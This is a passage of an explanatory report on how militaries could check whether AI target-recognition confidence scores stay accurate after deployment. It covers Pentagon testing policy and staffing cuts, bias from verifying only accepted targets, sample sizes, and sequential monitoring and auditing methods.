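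On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, CSIS reports. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the rules in force may already differ from the 2023 text. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as a welcome chance to tighten definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing, sped up fielding or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement over the use of force.

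Yearly reviews would let officials add a calibration requirement without another decade-long wait like the one between the 2012 and 2023 versions, but they would also give each new set of leaders an early chance to remove it.

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the UK Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI, refers readers to JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Part 1 of a Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow, and any Part 2 is guidance. The ministry's 2022 policy on ethical AI includes reliability among its five principles. Even if a reliability principle is binding, a programme team must still decide what to measure and could reasonably report accuracy alone.

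### Why outcomes and scores rarely meet

Official documents or close observers of the Pentagon describe several obstacles to matching scores with outcomes. Others are inferences from how armies work.

The claim that ground truth is scarce is partly an inference, but a safe one. An analyst looking at a satellite image can't walk up to the vehicle. Sending a patrol behind enemy lines to inspect a wreck would risk lives to validate a score, and an explosion may have destroyed the evidence. The share of detections whose identity an army eventually establishes is unknown.

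The Department of Defense's guidebook suggests methods for cases without ground truth, which confirms that testers face this problem. One method is metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should not affect the answer. Moving a picture a few pixels to the left, for example, shouldn't change the label from tank to truck. The method can expose erratic software, but a recogniser that called every bulldozer a tank with 0.95 confidence would pass.

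The split between supplier and user is better documented. The guidebook acknowledges that the government sometimes cannot query a model in isolation or examine its workings, so testers see only the finished system. If that system draws a box around a target without showing a score, the scores may exist only inside the supplier's software. The guidebook therefore tells programmes to secure access to test information in their contracts. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon also often can't use data from its own operations to train AI, because it did not obtain the rights from its vendors. It seems likely that in some programmes only the company has the scores and only the army has the outcomes.

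Even when a supplier is not an obstacle, the logs may omit the score. This is an inference, but the guidebook partly supports it, noting that detecting drift may depend on recording a model's inputs and outputs in ways that no single mission needs. A crew striking a launcher needs the label and the coordinates. Only someone checking months later whether 0.897 meant anything needs the score, the software version and the image. Storing these takes money and bandwidth that a programme manager can easily use for something else.

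Secrecy divides the records further. Even the number of software-aided strikes in Somalia is classified. Official testers have had trouble getting data too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the Pentagon test office's access to test data for about two months. The test office also lost some of the secure workspace its staff need for classified programmes. A contractor ran the repository that held the data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own.

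Models may also change before anyone has finished measuring them. War on the Rocks contrasts generative models, which change every few months, with the Pentagon's older single-task systems, which it describes as staying fixed. But the guidebook says of machine learning in general that continuous retraining has made fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". Recognisers in service probably vary in how often they change.

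Retraining can replace a model before anyone has finished checking its scores. Suppose developers replace a recogniser every 90 days. Each day it labels some objects with a score of about 0.897, and staff learn the true identity of five of them 60 days later. To measure accuracy at that score to within three percentage points, they need roughly 400 independent cases, or 80 days of detections. They learn the last identity on day 140, 50 days after the model was replaced. The result may still be a good guide to its successor if the retraining changed little, but somebody would have to show that.

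Incentives probably also matter, though the evidence is only circumstantial. A programme office gains little from confirming that its scores are sound, but finding them 15 points too high creates a problem for the office, its supplier and every unit that used the software. An office can therefore keep postponing the check even if nobody is suppressing anything.

### How checking only accepted targets flatters a recogniser

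When armies do establish outcomes, it is probably for the targets they acted on. Statistics from those cases can be badly misleading even if every outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose a recogniser produces 1,000 detections, 800 of them correct. Reviewers reject 150 of the incorrect ones and, by mistake, 50 of the correct ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |
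| Forwarded by reviewers | 750 | 50 | 800 | 94% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 50 | 150 | 200 | 25% |

Staff who follow up only the 800 forwarded detections will find that 94 percent were right. That figure fairly measures the recogniser and reviewers together, but the recogniser alone was right 80 percent of the time. Checking only forwarded detections, which is called selective verification, also hides the 50 real targets that the reviewers rejected.

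The effect on calibration can be worse than the effect on accuracy. If every label in the example had a score of 0.90, the scores would be 10 points too high overall but would appear about 4 points too low on the forwarded cases. Developers who recalibrated on those cases would raise the scores when they should lower them, and all 1,000 detections would then pass a threshold of 0.92 that they had previously failed.

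The size of the bias follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of being right, among forwarded labels = odds of being right, among all labels × (share of right labels forwarded ÷ share of wrong labels forwarded)

In the example, 800 labels are right and 200 are wrong, so the odds that a label is right are 4 to 1. Reviewers forward 93.75 percent of the right labels and 25 percent of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3.75. Multiplying 4 by 3.75 gives odds of 15 to 1 among the forwarded labels, which is the 94 percent in the table. If reviewers forwarded every label, the ratio would be 1 and the bias would disappear, but the review would have no benefit.

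By the same formula, follow-up of this kind can conceal a recogniser's decline. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage and the recogniser's accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent. With equally good reviewers, accuracy among forwarded labels falls only from 94 to 85 percent. If the reviewers notice a problem and become stricter, forwarding only 10 percent of wrong labels but still 93.75 percent of right ones, the figure returns to 93 percent. A monthly chart of confirmed targets would then show almost no change, although two in five of the software's labels were now wrong and the reviewers were catching many more errors.

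Strikes can also make mistakes harder to confirm than correct identifications. A burning tank is still recognisable, whereas the remains of a wrongly attacked van may be hard to identify or may lie in a town that no investigator can reach. Suppose forces attack all 800 forwarded targets, of which 750 are real and 50 are mistakes. If staff later establish the identity of 90 percent of the real targets but only half of the mistakes, they will count 675 right and 25 wrong, and report an accuracy of 96 percent when the true figure is 94 percent.

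The acceptance rate is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because reviewers may accept the recogniser's labels for bad reasons as well as good ones. In the example, reviewers accepted 800 of 1,000 labels. This matches the recogniser's accuracy only because their 50 mistaken rejections cancelled out their 50 mistaken acceptances. If reviewers had accepted every label, treating their decisions as the truth would have put accuracy at 100 percent.

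Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked Lavender by sampling from everyone the system had marked, not only people the army had attacked. Their check therefore avoided this bias, though it had the other faults described earlier. It is unknown how often armed forces rely on the biased kind of follow-up, but the earlier example shows what would happen if they did. Removing the bias would require outcomes for some of the rejected detections too.

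### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' tests of whether weapons work in operational conditions, and it is independent of the programmes that build them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated others.

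| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorised civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The figures come from GAO, and the first-row totals are sums of its breakdown by area. War on the Rocks describes the cut as roughly half, which fits the situation in January 2026, but the initial cut was two-thirds.

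The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the decision to shorten the list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Despite the shorter list, programmes per authorised civilian position rose from about 3.0 to 3.8, based on the January staffing figure. This ratio is only a rough indicator of workload, because it leaves out military staff and counts some administrative positions.

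The remaining officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought this increased the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. An inflated score could well be one of these shortfalls, since finding it takes somebody who knows enough statistics to ask for the scores. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Its summary doesn't give the number of programmes, out of the 173, that contain target recognition software, so these numbers describe the general capacity to oversee tests.

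The cuts came three months after a different Pentagon office published the guidebook, which advises keeping test teams in place after fielding. The test system already had problems before the cuts. In December 2025, GAO reported that Pentagon test policies did not fully incorporate leading practices, and it described the role of testing as reactive.

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that put speed first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes the strategy's aim as an "AI first" force, with new development timelines and measures of how each capability affects the mission. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements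 unless a statute imposes them. Federal law requires operational tests for major weapon programmes, so the board cannot waive those, but it could apparently waive a monitoring duty that existed only in a Pentagon manual.

For its October audit, GAO examined selected AI projects, including automatic target recognition, from a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. It surveyed officials responsible for ten projects. Three said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets. Six had identified risks in operational use. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

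The ten selected projects can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378. Some of the ten were at an early stage, so "don't know" may only mean that the plan had not been written yet. The guidebook still recommends planning at that stage, because the instruments needed for monitoring have to be designed into the system early. Even a "yes" would have been ambiguous, since monitoring can mean confirming that the software is running, watching for unusual inputs or comparing scores with outcomes. Only comparing scores with outcomes would show whether 89.7 percent was still justified.

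The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill more during a restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to resolve problems between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

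GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter stating its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, about a week after the report came out. Neither recommendation mentions scores. A fully staffed division might spend its time on training courses, though no one else seems likely to help a small programme design a calibration check.

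In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The documents for the record included the original article on Lavender. The list has no Pentagon official or supplier, so witnesses could raise concerns about accountability and human control, but nobody present could say what checks the military performs.

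Developers may check scores after deployment without publishing the results. Maven's developers, for example, may hold detailed tables of scores and outcomes by season and sensor. They would have good reason to keep these secret, because a table showing where a recogniser fails would also show an enemy how to hide. The audit suggests that such checks are not universal, since some officials close to the projects could not say whether monitoring would happen, but it doesn't show that the most important systems lack them.

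### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's position in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and said the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

This argument deserves more weight than critics sometimes give it, because delay can also kill people. If a new recogniser finds 80 of every 100 enemy launchers and the old one finds 60, delaying the new one for a year leaves 20 more in every 100 free to fire. Some of the existing delays are also hard to defend. War on the Rocks criticises the strategy but accepts that many of the barriers the strategy removed were overdue for removal. A single security authorisation for software can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developers may have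 replaced the version under review.

Defenders of testing reply that it speeds adoption. GAO describes responsible AI as the department's own method for speeding adoption, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. The commentary in War on the Rocks adds that commanders will not use tools they don't trust. That may be too optimistic. In the experiments described in the previous section, people relied on aids that did not warrant it, so software with inflated scores could spread quickly.

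The argument that testing slows deployment applies mainly to tests done before fielding. Comparing scores with outcomes afterwards need not delay anything, because the software is already in use and producing cases to check. It does take analysts away from other work, and a bad result could lead to pressure to withdraw a system that commanders like. Even so, a 30-day deadline for adopting new models makes the later check more valuable, since less testing will have been done beforehand.

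## How to validate scores over time and across conditions

Suppose an army checks 400 vehicles this summer and finds that labels scored 89.7 percent were right about 90 percent of the time. That result covers only one version of the software, in the places the army sampled, during one season. The best evidence on how long such results last comes from medicine, because hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients.

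### What hospitals and weather forecasters have found

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody can validate a medical risk model once and for all, because patients, instruments and definitions differ between hospitals and change over time. One of their examples is EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

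| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted ÷ observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. A hospital that monitored only this statistic would have missed the problem.

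The same happened to kidney injury models that researchers built on 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals and tested on patients up to 2012. Every type of model increasingly overestimated the risk, while the c-statistic, which measures ranking, stayed near 0.75. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and also found that calibration worsened earlier and further than ranking.

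Scores can become as unreliable at a new site as they can over time. The thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had a c-statistic near 0.90 on patients from another centre, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304, so its scores were far too extreme. Multiplying their log-odds by 0.304 to correct this would, on its own, change a score of 0.897 to 0.66.

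Sometimes the ranking fails too. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a c-statistic, which measures ranking, of 0.63. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Hospitals were already using it widely before anyone outside the company published such a test.

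Weather forecasters learn outcomes faster than hospitals do. A forecaster who gives one town a chance of rain every day has 365 outcomes a year, including days when nobody acted on the forecast. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) still recommends tracking calibration over time, because opposite errors, such as forecasts that are too high in summer and too low in winter, can cancel out in pooled figures.

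An army has fewer outcomes to check its scores against than weather forecasters or hospitals do, and those outcomes are less reliable. Forecasters can see whether it rained, and a hospital knows who died on its wards, but an army may never learn what was under a camouflage net. Medical outcomes can be doubtful too. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. Analysts who label blurred images of vehicles may not agree any more often.

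Scores can also become outdated faster in war than in medicine. EuroSCORE drifted over a decade, but an enemy can repaint its vehicles overnight and has good reason to choose paint that makes the software misclassify them. Experience with medical scores is therefore good evidence that scores need rechecking, but it gives little reason to think an army could recheck them at a similar cost.

### Setting up the test

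Testers should first write down what the score is supposed to mean, for example, "Of the vehicles that version 4.2 labels 'tank' with a score from 0.88 to 0.91, in infrared images taken from 30 to 60 degrees above the horizontal, over open farmland without snow, 88 to 91 percent are tanks." This statement is about vehicles, so twenty frames of one tank count once. It explicitly excludes snow. The conditions should be ones that the system records automatically, such as the sensor, angle, date and location.

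The testers then freeze the network, the steps that prepare its images, any recalibration formula and the threshold, since a change to any of them can change the scores. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, include version control and a plan for monitoring after fielding in their criteria for whether a military AI system is ready. They point out that a system that is ready when deployed may not stay ready.

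Test images should come from places and dates that the developers did not use in training. A random split of one collection is a much weaker test, because neighbouring images from the same flight appear in both the training and test sets. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures that had a c-statistic of 0.78 on a random split. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients of similar age, weight and history, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order. The network had apparently learned a good deal about which scanners hospitals used for patients with fractures, much as a target recogniser can learn the ground around a tank.

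From the first day of use, the system should log every score with the version, the time and the recorded conditions. It should include candidates below the threshold so that analysts can later work out what a lower threshold would have shown. These candidates may be extremely numerous, so the system could log all their scores but keep images for only a random one in a thousand. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, recommends building such recording into the system so that exercises and real missions supply test data. It also recommends that testers have rights to the data.

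The reviewers who establish ground truth should not see the software's label or score, which could sway them in doubtful cases. They also need better evidence than the software had, such as a later close-up, an image from a different sensor or a site visit after the front has moved. If two reviewers judge some of the same vehicles separately, their disagreements roughly indicate how reliable the judgments are. Reviewers should be able to answer "unknown", and the report should say how many times they did.

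Testers then report calibration for each condition, using the measures described earlier, together with the number of cases and the share of targets missed. They include the share missed because the usual calibration measures ignore misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of object detectors. In these studies, the main harm from changed conditions was that detectors missed objects, and recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the boxes remained less accurate.

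The programme should also decide beforehand which results will lead to recalibration and which to withdrawal. If labels scored 0.90 are right 80 percent of the time but higher-scoring labels are still right more often, recalibration may be enough. If high-scoring labels are no better than low-scoring ones, recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order cannot fix them, and the display should stop showing them in that condition. A written rule makes it harder for an office to decide later that a bad result was tolerable.

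Every update calls for a new test, but testers can reuse the old outcomes. An update doesn't change what a stored image shows, so testers can run the new version on the whole archive in an afternoon. This partly solves the earlier problem of developers replacing a model before its outcomes arrive. The archive has to contain images as well as scores, and developers must not train on the part reserved for testing. The new version may also mark objects that the old one ignored, and somebody will have to identify those. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that rapid configuration changes undermine testers' ability to generalise from any one test, so a programme can't carry over last year's calibration figure without retesting.

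### How many cases it takes

For independent cases and 95 percent confidence, the usual formula for the number of labelled cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected accuracy and d is the acceptable margin of error. With p = 0.897 it gives these numbers:

| Margin of error | Labelled cases needed in the score band |
|---|---|
| 3 points, one condition | 395 |
| 3 points in each of 20 conditions | 7,900 |
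| 1 point, one condition | 3,550 |
| 0.1 point, one condition | 355,000 |

Making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. No army is likely to identify the 355,000 independent vehicles needed to justify the decimal in one score band and one condition, which is another reason to drop it from the display. With 395 cases, an accurate display would read "about 90 percent", and the supporting record would give a range of 87 to 93 percent.

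These numbers apply to a single band of scores. If one detection in 25 falls in that band, testers who picked detections at random would have to identify about 9,900 to get 395 from it. They can avoid this by selecting detections by score, which they can look up before identifying anything. Bands nearer the middle of the scale need more cases, and an accuracy of about 60 percent requires 1,025 cases for a margin of 3 points.

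Outcomes for vehicles at the same site are rarely independent, so statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of vehicles per site and r is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten vehicles per site and an r of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, which raises the requirement from 395 cases to about 1,460, from 146 sites.

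If testers calculate a separate 95 percent interval for each of 20 conditions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one misses the true accuracy for its condition. To be 95 percent sure that all 20 intervals contain the true accuracy, they need about 940 cases per condition, or 18,800 in total.

A unit arriving in a new theatre can't wait for that, but it can run a much smaller check for serious failure. Suppose it establishes the true identity of 30 vehicles whose labels scored about 0.897, and stops displaying scores if 7 or more of the labels are wrong. If the scores are sound, it will stop displaying them about 3 percent of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 60 percent, the check will detect the problem 98 percent of the time. If accuracy has fallen only to 75 percent, the detection rate drops to 65 percent. The check would almost certainly have exposed a program like the Air Force's,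 which was right about a quarter of the time, but it can't confirm that a score of 90 percent is correct.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that the right amount of testing depends on the context, including urgency, risk and what users need. That is reasonable here, because thirty cases per condition may be plenty for software that only decides which images an analyst opens first, but far too few for software whose labels go straight into a queue of targets.

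### Including the detections nobody acted on

An army that follows up only the targets it struck will usually overestimate its recogniser's accuracy, as the earlier example of selective verification showed. It can avoid this by checking a random sample from every group of detections, including the rejected ones and those that reviewers forwarded but nobody attacked. The system should decide whether to sample a detection when it appears, before anyone knows what will happen to it. The chance of selection can differ between groups as long as the system records it for each one.

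Each checked case then gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated accuracy = sum of the weights of the correct cases ÷ sum of all the weights

In the earlier example, reviewers forwarded 800 detections, of which 750 were right, and rejected 200, of which 50 were right. Suppose staff check 100 from each group. A forwarded case had a 1 in 8 chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 8, while a rejected case gets a weight of 2.

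| | Checked | Right | Weight | Weighted number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded | 100 | 94 | 8 | 752 |
| Rejected | 100 | 25 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 119 | | 802 of 1,000 |

The estimate is 80.2 percent, plus or minus about 4 points, which is close to the true 80 percent. Without weights, the same 200 cases would give an estimate of 59.5 percent, because rejected detections make up half the sample but only a fifth of the total. Developers need the same weights when they recalibrate.

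Weights cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. If no drone can fly over one province, the result doesn't cover that province. To find missed vehicles, the army must also sample areas where the software marked nothing, which takes many checks because most of those areas contain no vehicles.

We鈥ights also do not solve the problem of outcomes that nobody can establish. Suppose staff can identify the vehicle in only 90 of the 100 forwarded cases, where the system was right in 85, and in only 70 of the 100 rejected cases, where it was right in 18. The system might be wrong in all 40 unknown cases or right in all of them, so its weighted accuracy on this sample could be anywhere from 71.6 to 85.6 percent. This range is wider than the sampling error, and checking more vehicles with the same share of unknowns would not narrow it. The army would do better to work on identifying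 the unknown vehicles.

Checking rejected detections requires sending drones to look at objects that staff have already dismissed, which is hard to justify to a commander who is short of drones. Drones that pass over the area for another reason can do some of this checking. An army can also test the system on its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, although its tanks may not look like the enemy's.

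### Repeated checks and false alarms

Ordinary statistical tests do not account for the repeated checks that monitoring involves. If staff run a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on fresh data every month, the probability of at least one false alarm within two years is 71 percent, even when the scores are sound. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A moving window of recent cases has the same weakness, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges in an interval used in an earlier version of the work.

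Sequential tests keep the chance of any false alarm below a fixed limit however often people look. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, present one as a series of bets that the system is making too many errors. The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth, and each new outcome changes it:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (z − ε)]

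Here z is 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right, ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The tester must choose λ before seeing the outcome. For a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

Suppose a programme accepts an error rate of up to 13 percent among labels scored about 0.897 and always uses a bet of 1. Each wrong label multiplies the wealth by 1.87, and each right one multiplies it by 0.87. Five wrong labels in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 22.9 and set off the alarm. If the true error rate is exactly 13 percent, the average multiplier is 0.13 × 1.87 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and can't become negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

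If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in the invented test from an earlier section, the alarm goes off after about 58 labelled cases on average. A smaller problem takes far longer to detect. At an error rate of 16 percent, it takes roughly 800 cases even with the best fixed bet (about 0.27). The test detects only an excess of errors, so detecting scores that are too low requires a second test in the other direction.

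A long record of good performance delays the alarm. After 100 cases with an error rate of 10.3 percent, the wealth would typically have shrunk to about 0.002. If a quarter of the labels were wrong from then on, the alarm would take about 174 more cases instead of 58. To avoid this delay, a programme can start a new test at every point in time and raise the alarm when any of them does, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) describe in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. False alarms will then occur eventually, so the programme has to control the average time between them.

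Podkopaev and Ramdas mainly wanted to avoid a different sort of unnecessary alarm. Many monitoring systems react to any change in the data, even a harmless one such as snow that the recogniser handles well. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm only when accuracy, calibration or another chosen measure is worse than in the original test by more than a set tolerance. It works for any kind of shift, but it needs labels, which can arrive in batches.

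The choice of measure affects what an alarm means. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) includes a squared loss like the Brier score, which can rise just because the images have become harder, even if the confidence scores fall to match. An alarm based on this loss is therefore a reason to check each score band before recalibrating.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

If outcomes arrive weeks after the labels, the simple betting test can go wrong, because errors with a shared cause arrive together and the test counts each one as separate evidence. Economists face a similar problem when forecasting several periods ahead, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) reports that simple multiplication is not valid for such forecasts without a correction. One rule from weather forecasting raises the alarm threshold from 20 to e × ln(k) ÷ 0.05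 for forecasts made k periods ahead. For five periods, the threshold is about 87. This correction keeps the guarantee but delays alarms.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) tried tests of this kind on real weather forecasts and in simulations in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. They found the tests competitive with existing methods, which require a fixed evaluation period. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with target recognition scores from a war.

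If outcomes never arrive, a programme can still track the angles and brightness of the images, the share of each label and the spread of the scores. It should also track technical problems with the data. In *Validation is not enough*, missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with loss of calibration than changes in the patients were, and often preceded it. The equivalents for a drone would be dropped frames, heavier image compression or missing location data.

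Some methods estimate the error rate without any labels. The simplest uses the scores themselves, so an average score of 0.95 gives an estimated error rate of 5 percent. This assumes that the scores match the detector's actual accuracy, which is what needs checking. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this method with 71 short radar recordings of buoys and ships off the Chinese coast, made over three days in varying seas. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error rates on the other 70.

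Estimating the error rate from the average score was off by about 32 percentage points when the detectors only had to separate targets from the background. This estimate was closer on recordings where the detectors worked well, because the measure gives mild and severe failures equal weight. A new method was off by about 2 points, or by 6 when there were five classes instead of two.

The new method compares the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose half the training examples were targets, and the detector now confidently labels only 10 percent of objects as targets. The method would estimate that about 40 percent of the labels are wrong. That is a good estimate if half the objects are still targets, as Zang and colleagues assume, but if targets have become rare, every label could be correct. In both cases, the average score would suggest almost no errors.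 As in the earlier gun barrel example, unlabelled images can't show which explanation is true, and in war the mix of targets changes all the time.

Label-free estimates are therefore most useful for deciding where to look. If the share of tank labels halves in one valley, staff can send the next available drone there to identify 30 vehicles. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) mentions similar earlier work that combined signals from the inputs with labels the monitor requested from experts. Cases chosen because they look suspicious will make the recogniser look worse than it is if they are included in the general accuracy figure without weights.

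### Showing a score only where someone has tested it

In *Military AI*, an opinion article, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that a confidence figure should always appear with the conditions in which it is valid. When a case falls outside those conditions, he adds, the system should have less authority to act and a person should take over more of the decision. Oktenli argues that officials could write these rules into procurement standards and audit compliance, whereas telling operators to trust a machine "appropriately" sets no standard that anyone can check.

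In the running example, the display might read "tank, about 90%, 395 cases, no snow, version 4.2". In snow it would read "tank, not tested in snow", with no percentage. This would have helped in the Air Force program, because the new sensor and viewing angle were on record. It would not help with launchers under tarpaulins or with a type of vehicle new to the software, such as a bulldozer, because the record would not show that these cases fall outside the tested conditions.

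The rule would also give programme offices a reason to define conditions broadly. An office that tested 390 vehicles in summer and 5 in winter could write "all seasons" and keep displaying its percentage on every screen. A standard would therefore need a minimum number of cases in each condition, probably 395 for a displayed percentage, based on the earlier figures.

Even a badly calibrated score can help an analyst decide what to check first, so withholding the figure can remove useful information. The software could hide the percentages but still use the scores to order the queue, at least until a check shows that the ranking is unreliable too. Nobody seems to have tested how operators respond to a missing figure. They might take it as a warning, or stop noticing it after a week in which half the labels had none.

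Reed's broader proposal is a military data standard that would tag every piece of data with its uncertainty, even data from equipment without AI, such as the device that reads fault codes on an F-16. Other software could then combine the tags into an overall figure for a commander. Reed argues that starting now would let the Pentagon settle its policy on AI later without holding up the engineering.

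A common format would make scores easier to log and compare, but a supplier could comply fully by filling the compulsory field with worthless numbers, such as raw softmax outputs. The tag would also need to include the software version, the tested conditions, the date of the last check and the number of independent cases, with "unknown" as a permitted entry.

Combining the tags is difficult because the result depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a location is right with 95 percent probability, the image is current with 95 percent probability and the label is right with 89.7 percent probability. If these are independent, all three are right 81 percent of the time; if not, the figure could be anywhere from 79.7 to 89.7 percent. That difference is tolerable for three inputs but could become very large with dozens. Reed concedes that measuring uncertainty is expensive, that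 many acceptable methods exist and that the combined uncertainty of a very complex system might approach 100 percent and be useless. These are good reasons to begin with a few important scores that people can check against outcomes, rather than with every fault reader in the Air Force.

### Cost, delay and secrecy

The time needed depends mostly on how staff establish what each vehicle was. If an analyst can do it in 15 minutes from later images, 7,900 cases take 1,975 hours, or about a year's work for one person. That is a small amount of work for a system that helps to choose targets. If each case takes an hour of drone time, the programme needs 7,900 flight hours, which most commanders would refuse in the middle of a war. The quick check of 30 vehicles in each of 20 conditions would need 600 flight hours.

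Browne and Bailey accept that thousands of test cases can slow deployment, but think the delay is worthwhile because of the harm a failure in combat could do. Porter and colleagues suggest that an army can reduce the delay by first fielding a system's least risky function under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. A recogniser could run in a new theatre for a month, logging labels and scores that nobody acts on, while staff identify a random sample of the vehicles. A unit under fire may reasonably prefer an unchecked recogniser to none, but it could still use the labels without percentages until the scores have been checked.

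Secrecy limits who can check the work, but most of the statistics can be checked without images. An outside auditor could receive a file with one row per sampled detection, listing the version, the score, a coded condition such as "condition 7", the detection's chance of being sampled, the relevant dates and the outcome ("right", "wrong" or "unknown"). The auditor could then recalculate calibration for each condition, check whether the number of cases supported a claimed margin of error, and find out whether an alarm went off and what the programme did next.

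The auditor would also want to know that nobody had removed embarrassing rows from the log. Before the outcomes are known, the programme could send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about its contents. When the full file arrives months later, the auditor can recompute the fingerprints and compare them. This can't reveal detections that the system never logged, so somebody must also inspect the logging software.

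The auditor cannot tell from the file whether the recorded outcomes are true, or whether "condition 7" resembles the place where the army is now fighting. An inspector with a security clearance has to judge both from the images and other evidence. If the inspector re-examines 100 randomly chosen outcomes and finds no mistakes, the error rate among the outcomes is probably below 3 percent. Errors at a 3 percent rate could still shift the measured accuracy by up to 3 percentage points, which is as much as the margin of error in a sample of 395.
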